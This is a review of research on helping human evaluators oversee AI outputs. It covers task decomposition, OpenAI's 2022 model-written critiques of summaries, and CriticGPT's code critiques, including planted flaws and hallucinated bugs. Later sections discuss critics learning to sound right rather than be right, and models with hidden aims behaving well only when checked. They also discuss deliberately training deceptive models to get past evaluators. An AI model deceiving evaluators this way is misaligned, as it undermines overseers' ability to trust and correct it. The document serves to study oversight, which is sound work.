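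These are the largest gains in any of the studies with people, but they are gains in repairing programs, not judging them. The programmers could submit a program as often as they liked and stop once it passed every hidden test, so they never had to decide whether it was correct. Evaluators of summaries or advice have no such tests. Wen and colleagues also did not include programs chosen for subtle errors that people tend to overlook, where evaluators most need help.

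People can rate decomposition well even when it doesn't measurably improve their results. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) gave 18 people an ordinary chat tool and two tools that divided an analysis into editable steps or phases, in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*. Participants felt more in control with the divided tools and found it easier to verify the work, but they were no more successful and no faster. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect, though probably not one as large as Wen and colleagues found.

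In *DxHF*, the closest test to ordinary RLHF work, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 160 people choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers. People saw either the plain text alone or an interface that also split both answers into single claims, faded the less relevant claims and linked similar ones. With the interface, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, but the average comparison took 18 seconds longer. Among people who were not fully certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. "Correct" meant matching the choice recorded in an existing set of human preferences, so the study measured agreement with earlier evaluators more than truth.

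The extra time is not surprising, since the full answers remained available and evaluators had the claims to read as well. Shi and colleagues do not recommend the interface for judging tone, style or overall coherence. One participant warned that someone who studies the claims may never read the text as a whole, which was also a weakness of the book summaries.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found gains in speed and accuracy. Their 125 participants looked for errors in worked solutions to school mathematics problems. With solutions shown as ordinary text, they detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. Three interactive displays, most of which revealed one step at a time, raised detection to between 80.6% and 85.6% and cut the time to about 58 to 60 seconds. The ordinary text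 was already divided into steps, so the benefit came from the presentation, which also included colored variables and a summary of the problem. Nine-tenths of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained a planted error, so the study is weak evidence of how often people would reject correct ones.

For long summaries, the evidence favors having evaluators judge the summary in parts, but not having them skip the source. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people judge the faithfulness of 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles, either as a whole or clause by clause. On the stories, the typical spread between evaluators' scores fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 when they judged clauses. Judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in much the same order as judging all of them, so evaluators can skip the other half. Closer agreement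 does not prove greater accuracy, although both methods ranked the summarization systems the same way.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether it helps to direct evaluators to the relevant parts of a text. They highlighted the sentences in a story that were relevant to each clause and asked evaluators to find planted errors. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them. The median time per clause was 41.4 seconds without highlights, 48.2 with automatic ones and 40.4 with ones the researchers picked by hand. Over the first five clauses, the hand-picked highlights cut the time from 115.6 seconds to 60.4, but the advantage disappeared as evaluators got to know the story. Good highlights might therefore save time for an evaluator who makes only a few judgments per text, as in the book project. However, almost all of the evaluators who answered a questionnaire said they had needed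 to read the whole source.

Kim and colleagues' evaluators needed about 11 hours to check five summaries of one book, even though they had already read the book and the summaries were split into separate claims. That is nearly as long as Wu and colleagues' evaluators took to read one book. It works out at more than 5 minutes per claim and $40 per summary. Part of the time went on finding quotations to justify each verdict, and one evaluator reported knowing at once whether a claim was true but struggling to find a passage that proved it.

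Some tasks may not divide into parts that people can judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by expertise instead. A specialist who cannot identify the right answer to a question that spans several fields may still be able to rule out a wrong one, and training can use these partial judgments.

Developers can also use decomposition to save on computing costs for model judges, rather than on evaluators' time. *PremiseCheck* (2026) checks comments in peer reviews by splitting each one into premises and having a model compare these with the paper under review. Four specialized judging models were at or near chance when they assessed whole comments, but came within one point of GPT-5.5's score when they received the premises. A fifth model got worse because it rejected many correct premises.

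## Model-written critiques of summaries, 2022

In the book project, evaluators had to find a summary's flaws by themselves. For OpenAI's next trial, Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to criticize short summaries, including its own, and tested whether evaluators found more flaws when they had its critiques to check. They reported that these evaluators found about 50% more, in roughly the same time. There is much weaker evidence that the critiques also helped evaluators pick the better of two summaries, which is the judgment RLHF normally needs.

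### One model for every step

The trial used topic-based summarization, in which each question is about one aspect of a text and the answer is a summary of up to a paragraph. Evaluators wrote over 6,000 questions and answers about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They avoided questions that a keyword search could answer. They typically also included a question on a topic that the text did not cover, for which the right response was an empty answer.

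A single model learned to answer these questions, judge the answers, criticize them and improve them. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does whatever needs doing himself. It ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", a character from the video game Minecraft. The question is about the story's setting.

| Task | What the model receives | Output in the example |
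|---|---|---|
| Answer | Text and question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
| Judge the answer | Text, question and answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Critique | Text, question and answer | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | All of the above and the critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Refine | All of the above and the critique | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

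Most of these tasks start from something the model has written, so Saunders and colleagues collected the training data in rounds. Evaluators first wrote questions and answers, and a model learned to imitate them. Next, evaluators criticized and corrected that model's answers. After another round of training, they judged the new model's critiques. For topic-based summaries, the final training set held about 15,000 critiques, 14,000 improved answers and 42,000 judgments of whether a critique was helpful. Each critique had to make one specific point, and evaluators rated its severity as minor, medium, major or critical, each about twice as bad as the one before.

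The same model did everything, including writing the answers and criticizing them, because a weaker critic might miss mistakes that the model writing the answers could have detected. Using one model should avoid this problem, although the model could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why.

The critic had to produce a critique even when an answer was perfect, so Saunders and colleagues filtered out bad critiques using the model's own prediction of whether an evaluator would call them helpful. The score is Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]), where each term is the probability that the model assigns to that reply. One answer about Noël Oakeshott's family mentioned four children, and the evaluator accepted critiques asking for their names, which scored around 0.94. The evaluator rejected a critique saying that the answer should mention her father's opposition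 to her marriage, although it scored 0.83. The score was therefore useful for ranking critiques, but a high score did not guarantee a good critique.

The critic was better than OpenAI's earlier instruction-following models, which had no special training for the task, but evaluators still found its critiques helpful substantially less often than human-written ones. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to find fault with. Large models could also use critiques to improve their answers, at least when they picked the most promising of eight critiques. But writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well.

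### The experiment with evaluators

For the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. These were longer than the training passages because the researchers expected help to matter more on longer texts. Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and the same evaluator wrote the other two, an honest answer and one meant to mislead through a flaw that would be hard to detect.

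Six other evaluators, none of whom had seen the passage, then worked on each question. Each received one of the three answers, with or without help, so that together the six covered every combination. They had to list as many different flaws as they could while reading only as much of the passage as necessary. They had no time limit and were to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

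To help evaluators, the model wrote eight critiques at different sampling temperatures, and any duplicates were removed. Evaluators saw the critiques in order of predicted helpfulness, each with its score beside it, and could click a button to copy one into their own list and edit it.

Evaluators who were shown model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws than unaided evaluators, with increases for all three kinds of answer. They copied most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of the copied ones. They copied about as many critiques as unaided evaluators reported in total, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. Part of this drop is probably because the model had already described flaws they would have found anyway. Some may also have searched less carefully once they had a list to work from, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

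Seeing the critiques raised the share of the model's answers that evaluators criticized from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9. About half of the answers that would otherwise have received no criticism therefore received some.

### Better judgment or more complaints

Evaluators seem to have given lower ratings both because they noticed real mistakes and because the critic made them fussier. Reports of minor flaws and omissions increased the most, but evaluators also reported more major and critical flaws and more factual errors.

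Saunders and colleagues published randomly chosen cases, but only from those in which every evaluator with help had copied at least one critique, so the samples make the critic look more useful than it was on average. In one story, the narrator finds a coworker dead. An honest summary mentioned looking for him "at the court", and an unaided evaluator gave it a 7. The critic pointed out that the two men worked at a golf course, and the evaluator who saw this critique gave the summary a 5.

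Another question was about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The model listed them, and an unaided evaluator again gave the answer a 7. The aided evaluator gave it a 5 after copying a critique that the answer did not say the Treasury was the government's finance department. The model had given this critique a helpfulness score of only 0.17, and the question was not about what kind of department the Treasury was.

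Critiques may have made some judgments too lenient. One question asked what an article on Orthodox Jewish converts said about forbidden things, and the model left the answer blank. An unaided evaluator called this a critical flaw and gave it a 2. An evaluator who had critiques copied one about a single missing fact, a rabbi's ruling on a marriage, and gave the blank answer a 5. The critique could have led the second evaluator to treat the answer as merely incomplete, but because different people made the two judgments, it may not have caused the difference.

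### Flaws planted on purpose

Saunders and colleagues used the misleading answers to test whether the extra critiques identified real flaws. The writer of each answer recorded its intended flaw, then later checked whether the other evaluators had found it and judged the rest of their critiques.

| On misleading answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
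| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The error bars show one standard error, so they are narrower than the 95% intervals many studies report. Assuming the two groups are independent, the gain in intended flaws is about 2.5 standard errors and the gain in valid critiques is about 3, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The small rise in novel critiques is less than one standard error and could easily be noise.

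A rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds, but the paper's list of contributions gives it as 50%. The data are uncertain enough to be consistent with either figure. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), gives the two rates instead, which are safer to quote. The 45% rate also shows that evaluators given eight critiques still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

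The steady share of valid critiques is reassuring, since evaluators were not accepting whatever the critic offered. But they also made more mistakes in total. Dividing the valid critiques by their share gives about 0.85 critiques per answer without help and 1.35 with it, so invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 per answer to 0.39. For every six misleading answers, help added roughly two valid critiques and one invalid one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the reported flaws are, because one false report of a critical error can distort a rating more than two correct reports of minor omissions improve it.

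The planted flaws varied in subtlety. In one answer about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, the writer replaced "police service" with "judges", so the ministry appeared to prevent crimes by judges. The unaided evaluator missed this and complained about omitted duties, while the evaluator who saw critiques copied one that identified the error. In another answer, the writer had soldiers come for a girl's mother instead of her father, and both evaluators noticed. Both missed the flaw in a misleading answer about the Isle of Man Treasury, which omitted that the Treasury had almost 50 responsibilities.

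Jan Leike, one of the researchers, discussed this weakness in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). An audience member asked why the planted flaws, which were meant to be subtle, seemed less subtle than those in the model's answers. Leike conceded that people may plant flaws that are not hard to find. Another person worried that planting a flaw might change an answer's style, so evaluators could spot the change without understanding the mistake. Leike agreed that removing such clues could be hard. Neither problem explains why help raised the detection rate, since both groups saw the same answers, but both make it harder to predict how well critiques would reveal a model's own most convincing errors.

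### More flaws in the same time

The clearest timings come from an earlier trial, in which Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques. The last column below is the average time divided by the average number of flaws.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per answer | Flaws reported per answer | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

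With eight critiques, evaluators needed 44% less time for each flaw they reported but no less time for each answer. Four critiques may have saved about half a minute per answer, though the difference is only around one standard error. A developer collecting lists of flaws would therefore get many more flaws from each hour of evaluators' work. If the developer only wants a single rating per answer, the critiques would make the check more thorough but not faster.

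The instructions help explain why the time per answer stayed the same. Evaluators were supposed to keep looking for flaws until they had covered nearly everything, even if they found the first one quickly. Those who received critiques also had to read them and check them against the passage. In the main experiment, each additional flaw was associated with about one more minute of work. After Saunders and colleagues controlled for the number of flaws, help made no difference to the time. An evaluator who copied two critiques with a click took about as long as one who found and wrote two alone, which suggests that evaluators spent most of their time reading and checking.

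Evaluators probably did not read every passage in full. At the book project's pace of 2.5 minutes per 600 tokens, the passages in the main experiment would have taken between 8.5 and 16 minutes to read, but the whole task took at most around ten minutes. Someone who skims a passage can easily miss an omission in the summary, because nothing in the summary points to the missing material. This may be why the critic, which had the whole passage as input, helped most with omissions.

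Quotations should save evaluators time if much of their work is finding the right place in the text. Saunders and colleagues retrained the model to support each critique with quotes from the answer or the passage. Clicking on a critique highlighted its quotes, and a button took the evaluator to them. The quotes saved a little under a minute but did not help evaluators find more flaws. A much simpler program, which highlighted the longest strings of words shared by a critique and the passage, saved almost as much time. The benefit seems to have come mostly from showing evaluators where to look, and little from the model's skill in choosing evidence.

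### The abandoned comparison test

Finding more flaws does not necessarily change which of two answers an evaluator chooses, and a reward model learns from those choices. If critiques lowered both answers' ratings by 0.7 points, the average drop for model-written answers, the same answer would still be rated higher.

Critiques did make evaluators faster in the comparison test that Saunders and colleagues tried first and then dropped, though the paper does not report by how much. This is plausibly because evaluators can stop comparing once one answer is clearly worse, but have no such stopping point when searching for every flaw.

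Accuracy clearly improved only with human-written critiques, which suggests that critiques can help evaluators make comparisons if they are good enough. The model's critiques were less helpful than human ones, so one would expect them to have a smaller effect, which the test may have been too small to detect.

Small gains in comparison accuracy take many trials to detect because each comparison is only right or wrong. Suppose critiques raise accuracy from 75% to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 comparisons with critiques and another 1,100 without. They would also need five more people to judge each pair of answers to establish the correct choice. With a planted flaw, one person who knows where it is can check whether an evaluator found it. The switch to finding flaws was therefore sensible, but it left the most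 direct question about RLHF, whether critiques make comparisons more accurate, without a clear answer.

### How much an easy task can show

Saunders and colleagues called their results a proof of concept and acknowledged their limits. People can already judge short summaries fairly well, so critiques can do little to improve their judgments or save them time. On a harder task, evaluators might gain more because they would miss more on their own, or less because they would be less able to tell a valid critique from an invalid one. In Filan's 2023 interview *24*, Leike described some preliminary experiments in which people who could not program tried to find problems in code with an assistant's help but did not know what to ask it. Evaluators apparently need some knowledge of the subject before an assistant is of much use.

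The summaries also had no firm standard of correctness. When evaluators ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked the answers. This is evidence against the method's assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers, but it doesn't refute it, because two people can agree that both critiques are valid and still disagree about which is more useful. It does show that ranking critiques was still subjective. On subjective tasks, evaluators want different things, so every answer may draw criticism from at least one of them.

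Some questions may not get easier at any stage. Saunders and colleagues give the example of evaluating a plan to solve climate change. This may require answers to complex economic questions, and those answers may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

The critic also learned from the same group of people that it later helped. The researchers described this as using the model to make evaluators more careful, which seems fair. The critic could remind a tired or hurried evaluator of a flaw that a colleague would have noticed, but that is different from pointing out a flaw that no one in the group would have seen. Since the critic learned only by imitation, without reinforcement learning, it was unlikely to write critiques that no evaluator would have written. This probably limited its usefulness, but learning by imitation also gave it no training incentive to write critiques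 that were persuasive and wrong.

The project did not train a new summarizer on the judgments evaluators made with help from model-written critiques, which the researchers suggested as a next step. The experiment therefore does not show whether reporting 50% more flaws, many of them minor, would lead to better summaries.

### Reactions from alignment researchers

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) cited the 50% gain in support of assisted evaluation, one of three main parts of its plan for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The long-term aim was for AI systems to do alignment research while people reviewed it. OpenAI also warned that assistance could amplify even subtle biases and inconsistencies in the assistant. If the same critic helped every evaluator, for example, they might all miss the same kind of flaw, and averaging their verdicts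 would not correct it.

In a talk in early 2023, Leike described the benefit of critiques as "a more subtle effect" and hoped for a stronger one in future. He was more enthusiastic about the method of measuring it. A good test of assistance needs a realistic task that is too hard for people to judge alone, but the researchers must know the right answer, and these requirements usually conflict. Planting a flaw in a realistic answer avoids this conflict, because the researchers know that the altered version is worse even if they could not have judged the original. Leike credited the idea to William Saunders and told the audience that if they remembered only one thing from the talk, it should be this method.

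Developers want assistance for evaluators because RLHF may reward answers that merely sound right. Filan's deeper objection was that if people train the critic by judging its critiques, it may likewise learn to write critiques that merely sound right. Evaluators who rely on it would then get better at noticing things that seem like problems, and would train the next critic accordingly. The process could settle into this state as easily as into one where the critiques are sound.

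Leike called this a valid concern and thought experiments could measure it. Researchers could deliberately train a deceptive model and see how much effort it took to get past evaluators and their assistants. They could also have a model plant the flaws and then check the model's stated reason for thinking the altered answer was worse, which is easier than finding the flaw unaided. When Filan pressed the point, Leike accepted that this would not strictly be ground truth. The 2022 results offer some reassurance, since the share of valid critiques hardly changed with help. They cannot rule out Filan's scenario, because the project did not include the repeated rounds of training on assisted judgments that it concerns.

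Other critics questioned the plan more than the experiment. Larsen and Lifland (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, listed self-criticism and book summaries as OpenAI's first experiments with AI-assisted oversight. Larsen objected that the approach was almost entirely about giving models the right training signal and did not explain how to deal with deception. A model with unintended aims could behave well whenever it expected people to check its work, and better critiques of that work would not necessarily reveal those aims. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* doubted that AI assistants should be the main source of alignment research. It granted that such research might be easier to evaluate than to produce, but noted that evaluating it was already difficult. Evaluating alignment research is very different from checking a paragraph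 against a short story, so success with summaries is only slight evidence that critiques would help with it.

Saunders and colleagues wanted to move to harder tasks with more objective answers, and suggested programming, mathematics and questions about whole books. In its August plan, OpenAI reported that it was already preparing coding tasks that unaided evaluators would find very hard to judge. Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critics on code, this time training them partly with reinforcement learning.

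## A critic for code, 2024

McAleese and colleagues chose code for OpenAI's next critic partly because whether a program has a bug is less a matter of opinion than whether a summary omits something important. They also expected future AI research assistants to write a lot of code, and ChatGPT's buggy programs were already a practical problem. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that read a programming request and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote comments attached to quoted pieces of the code. People who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people who worked alone, but they also reported more nonexistent problems. McAleese and colleagues did not say whether the critiques made reviewers faster.

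One request was for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. A file in "/safedir_private", for example, would pass the check. An evaluator who has read the comment can easily confirm this. CriticGPT also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although the request did not mention writing. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other points.

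### Planting bugs to train the critic

OpenAI collected real requests to ChatGPT where at least half the lines of the answer were Python code. Evaluators then inserted subtle bugs into the code, a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering, and described each bug as if they had just found it while reviewing someone else's work. The 2022 method of intended flaws works the same way, but here it produced training data as well as test questions.

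Evaluators ran an existing critic on the altered code to keep the bugs from being too easy to find, and checked that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries. This filter is fairly weak, since a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing it at least once in three tries. The rule therefore mostly excluded bugs that the critic caught nearly every time, and McAleese and colleagues did not enforce it strictly. Even so, it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. The researchers updated the critic used in this check twice, so evaluators chose many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

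The evaluator who had inserted a bug then ranked four critiques of the altered program. Models had written three of them, and the fourth, the "gold" critique, consisted of the evaluator's own bug descriptions. Evaluators scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a small and unhelpful complaint?
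- Did it contain a hallucinated bug, meaning a problem that does not exist?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

Evaluators usually rated their own critiques higher than other people did, though they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more complete than the gold critique.

The remaining steps followed ordinary RLHF. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Unlike the imitation training used in 2022, this gave the critic an incentive to be persuasive. The inserted bugs partly counteract this, because a fluent critique that misses the bug will get a low rating. However, they do not help an evaluator judge a false but plausible comment about another line.

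The training data contained about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones, based on dividing the paper's token totals by its averages. Altered programs were thus a smaller share than the "large majority" McAleese and colleagues describe. Each altered program came with three model-written critiques and each unaltered one with four, roughly 45,000 in all. Collecting the data took several months.

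### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to judge

One inserted bug in the paper uses the Python expression `[ [] ] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it *n* times, though it looks as if it creates *n* separate lists. Anything the program adds to one list also appears in all the others. A program that used this line to sort students into classes would put every student in every class. The correct version, `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, makes separate lists. Neither line causes an error message, and they behave identically when *n* is 1, so a quick test could easily miss the difference.

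Suppose one critique explains this bug, and another recommends clearer variable names and a check for empty input. An evaluator who does not know this quirk of Python might prefer the second critique, since everything in it is easy to confirm, while one who knows the quirk would prefer the first. If both evaluators can read a description of the bug, they will probably agree that the first critique is better, because the second missed the most serious problem.

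McAleese and colleagues found that evaluators agreed much more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Evaluators also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of the bug. Some of the disagreement without a description may have come from the programs themselves, which were low-rated answers that nobody had selected for having a well-described bug.

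More consistent ratings seem to have produced a better critic. Critics trained only on unaltered code were much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings made the reward model worse. They tested these critics only with ratings by GPT-4, so this evidence is weaker than their main results.

Checking whether a critique names the known bug also identifies critics that are right for the wrong reason. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models judged whether short hardware designs matched their specifications. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them. A test that counted only verdicts would have given it credit for all 74%.

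When a computer can check the corrected program, human ratings may be unnecessary. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic according to how well another model could fix its code after reading the critique. McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for long, open-ended tasks with no such check. For example, a person can plant a factual error in an essay even though no program can test whether the essay is correct.

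### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning alone led CriticGPT to make fewer comments. A higher share of them were true, but the model could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that makes the model keep looking for problems and uses the reward model to choose among the results.

CriticGPT begins each comment by quoting part of the program. The search adds the marker that opens a quotation to the end of the critique, so the model has to pick another piece of code and comment on it. The steps are:

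1. Add the marker and let the model continue in four different ways.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Add the marker to each of those two and let the model continue each in four ways, which gives eight longer critiques.
4. Keep the best two again, and repeat until there have been four rounds.

The first round produces four candidates and each of the other three produces eight, for a total of 28. With *n* continuations, *k* critiques kept and *d* rounds, the number is *n* × (*k* × (*d* − 1) + 1), or 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. The short critiques from the first round remain candidates, so the search does not have to choose a long one. It picks the critique with the highest value of

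reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

The length bonus sets how large a drop in score is acceptable for each additional comment. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with four comments scores 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins. With a bonus of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one wins. A critique with more comments is more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages per critique. Their main results use the setting that gives four.

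An organization can change the bonus without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best. A missed bug can leave a bad answer with a good rating, and a hallucinated bug can give a good answer a bad rating. Finding out which error does more damage to the final model would require collecting separate data and training a separate model for each setting, which the researchers judged too expensive.

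The same search with the reward model also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they still contained more false and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. Training the critic therefore improved its critiques in a way that the search alone did not.

### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs kept out of training and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made. To find natural bugs, they looked for programs that an evaluator had rated poorly during ordinary training work, clearly explaining what was wrong.

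| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An evaluator edited ChatGPT's program | ChatGPT made the mistake and an evaluator caught it |
| Difficulty for people | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Model's critique preferred to an unaided person's | More than 80% of comparisons | 62.8% of comparisons |

An 80% preference rate means four wins for every loss, while 62.8% means about 1.7. The critic probably did better on inserted bugs partly because it had trained mostly on bugs of that kind. Unaided people also found those bugs harder, leaving more room for improvement. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than people did. By a rough extrapolation, an untrained critic would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match the trained one on inserted bugs.

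The people in this comparison reported a median of five years' experience with Python. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular library works, and some bugs were hard to find. McAleese and colleagues consider the participants representative of the people who rate ChatGPT's code, and do not doubt that some programmers could beat the critics.

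Training on inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, though not completely. Before the search was added, CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so its improvement over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on inserted ones. The search partly made up for this. Even without the search, CriticGPT was more thorough and more precise on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained for about as long, which is a fairer comparison.

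The natural bugs are a better guide to how useful the critic would be in practice, but an unaided evaluator had already caught every one of them. The set therefore could not include mistakes that evaluators miss, where a critic is most valuable.

Later work suggests that how bugs are planted strongly affects how hard they are to catch. Mahmud compared real and artificial bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. In the 2024 study, the inserted bugs were the harder ones, but OpenAI's evaluators were trying to get theirs past a critic, whereas Mahmud's came from automatically changing a single operator, such as turning "less than" into "greater than".

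McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs, hoping these would look more like a model's usual mistakes. Leike had made the same argument in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Simply asking a model for bugs has not been enough to get realistic ones. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model given plain instructions to insert bugs mostly made superficial one-line changes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) describes how a model rewarded only for making programs fail their tests can drift toward unrealistic bugs, and uses a collection of reference bugs to keep the model's bugs more realistic.

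Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, collected accidental rather than deliberate bugs by asking a model to add a feature to an existing program and keeping the cases where it broke something. Training on 1,200 bugs that included these accidental ones gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 from other collections. All three projects trained models to repair code, so they are only indirect evidence about how to train a critic.

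### What people added to the critic

In the assisted condition, evaluators received a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. Most often they kept a comment unchanged or deleted it. They less often edited the wording or added new comments.

Other evaluators, who had a description of the known bug, then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them. McAleese and colleagues report three preference rates for natural bugs.

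| Comparison | Preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person with CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction, so the 95% interval for assisted people would run from roughly 56% to 65%, clearly above the 50% expected if the help made no difference. The gap between the first two rates is only 2.4 points and could easily be noise, so it doesn't show that people made the critic's work worse.

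People working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unaided people, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their main contribution was to remove bad comments. Unaided people's critiques contained the fewest hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, followed by those of people working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. For a given level of comprehensiveness, people working with CriticGPT also included fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the length bonus.

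Some of the difference between people and models comes from how errors were counted. Evaluators recorded whether a critique contained at least one false problem, so longer critiques had more chances to fail. If each comment has an independent 10% chance of being false, a critique with four comments has a 34% chance of containing a false problem. CriticGPT could therefore look much less reliable than a person even if its individual comments were equally reliable. Measuring errors per critique is still useful, because one convincing but false report of a serious bug may make an evaluator reject a good program.

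People with assistance also let through false problems that they probably would not have thought of alone. OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that evaluators sometimes give wrong ratings after seeing a hallucinated problem. An example in the paper shows how easily this over-reliance can happen. CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program and warned that it used a risky name for a library and ignored a tag that helps detect tampering with messages. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucinated bug, but they do not say which. An evaluator who knows little about encryption would struggle to decide which comment to delete.

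### What "60%" measures

OpenAI's announcement summarized the result by saying that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". A heise online news report, *CriticGPT*, turned this into the different and much stronger claim that people who use CriticGPT for coding perform 60% better than people who use only ChatGPT.

The original figure is the 60.4% preference rate in the table. Ties counted as half a win for each side, so the rate would have been 50% if assistance had made no difference. The rate measures how often evaluators preferred the assisted critique, not how much better it was. If every assisted critique had been slightly clearer and otherwise identical, the rate could have been close to 100% without anyone finding another bug. A 60% gain in accuracy, by contrast, would mean something like an increase from 50% correct to 80% correct.

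Evaluators also compared critiques, rather than answers as in ordinary RLHF. An assisted evaluator who finds three bugs will probably write the preferred critique, but may give the program the same low rating as an unaided evaluator who finds one. McAleese and colleagues warn that style influences preferences, which can make models look better than they are. Giving evaluators a description of the bug should reduce this effect, but probably does not remove it.

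OpenAI's use of 63% for two different comparisons can also cause confusion. In the paper's abstract, it is how often evaluators preferred model-written critiques to those of unaided people. In the announcement, it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, since the two rates, 62.8% and 62.7%, round to 63%.

### No measured saving of time

Unaided evaluators took a median of about 50 minutes to review one program, although the programs were short. They could run the code and look things up, and they declined only 4% of the tasks, mostly because the request was broken or not in English. The evaluators who checked summaries in 2022 spent about six minutes on each answer. At 50 minutes each, 100 code reviews would take more than 80 hours, so even a modest time saving would be valuable.

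McAleese and colleagues give no corresponding time for assisted evaluators. Keeping or deleting a comment should be quicker than writing one. But someone who has to run the program or read a manual to check a claim may spend as long checking as they would have spent looking for bugs without help. Critiques had not reduced the time per answer in 2022, and they could have failed to reduce it here too.

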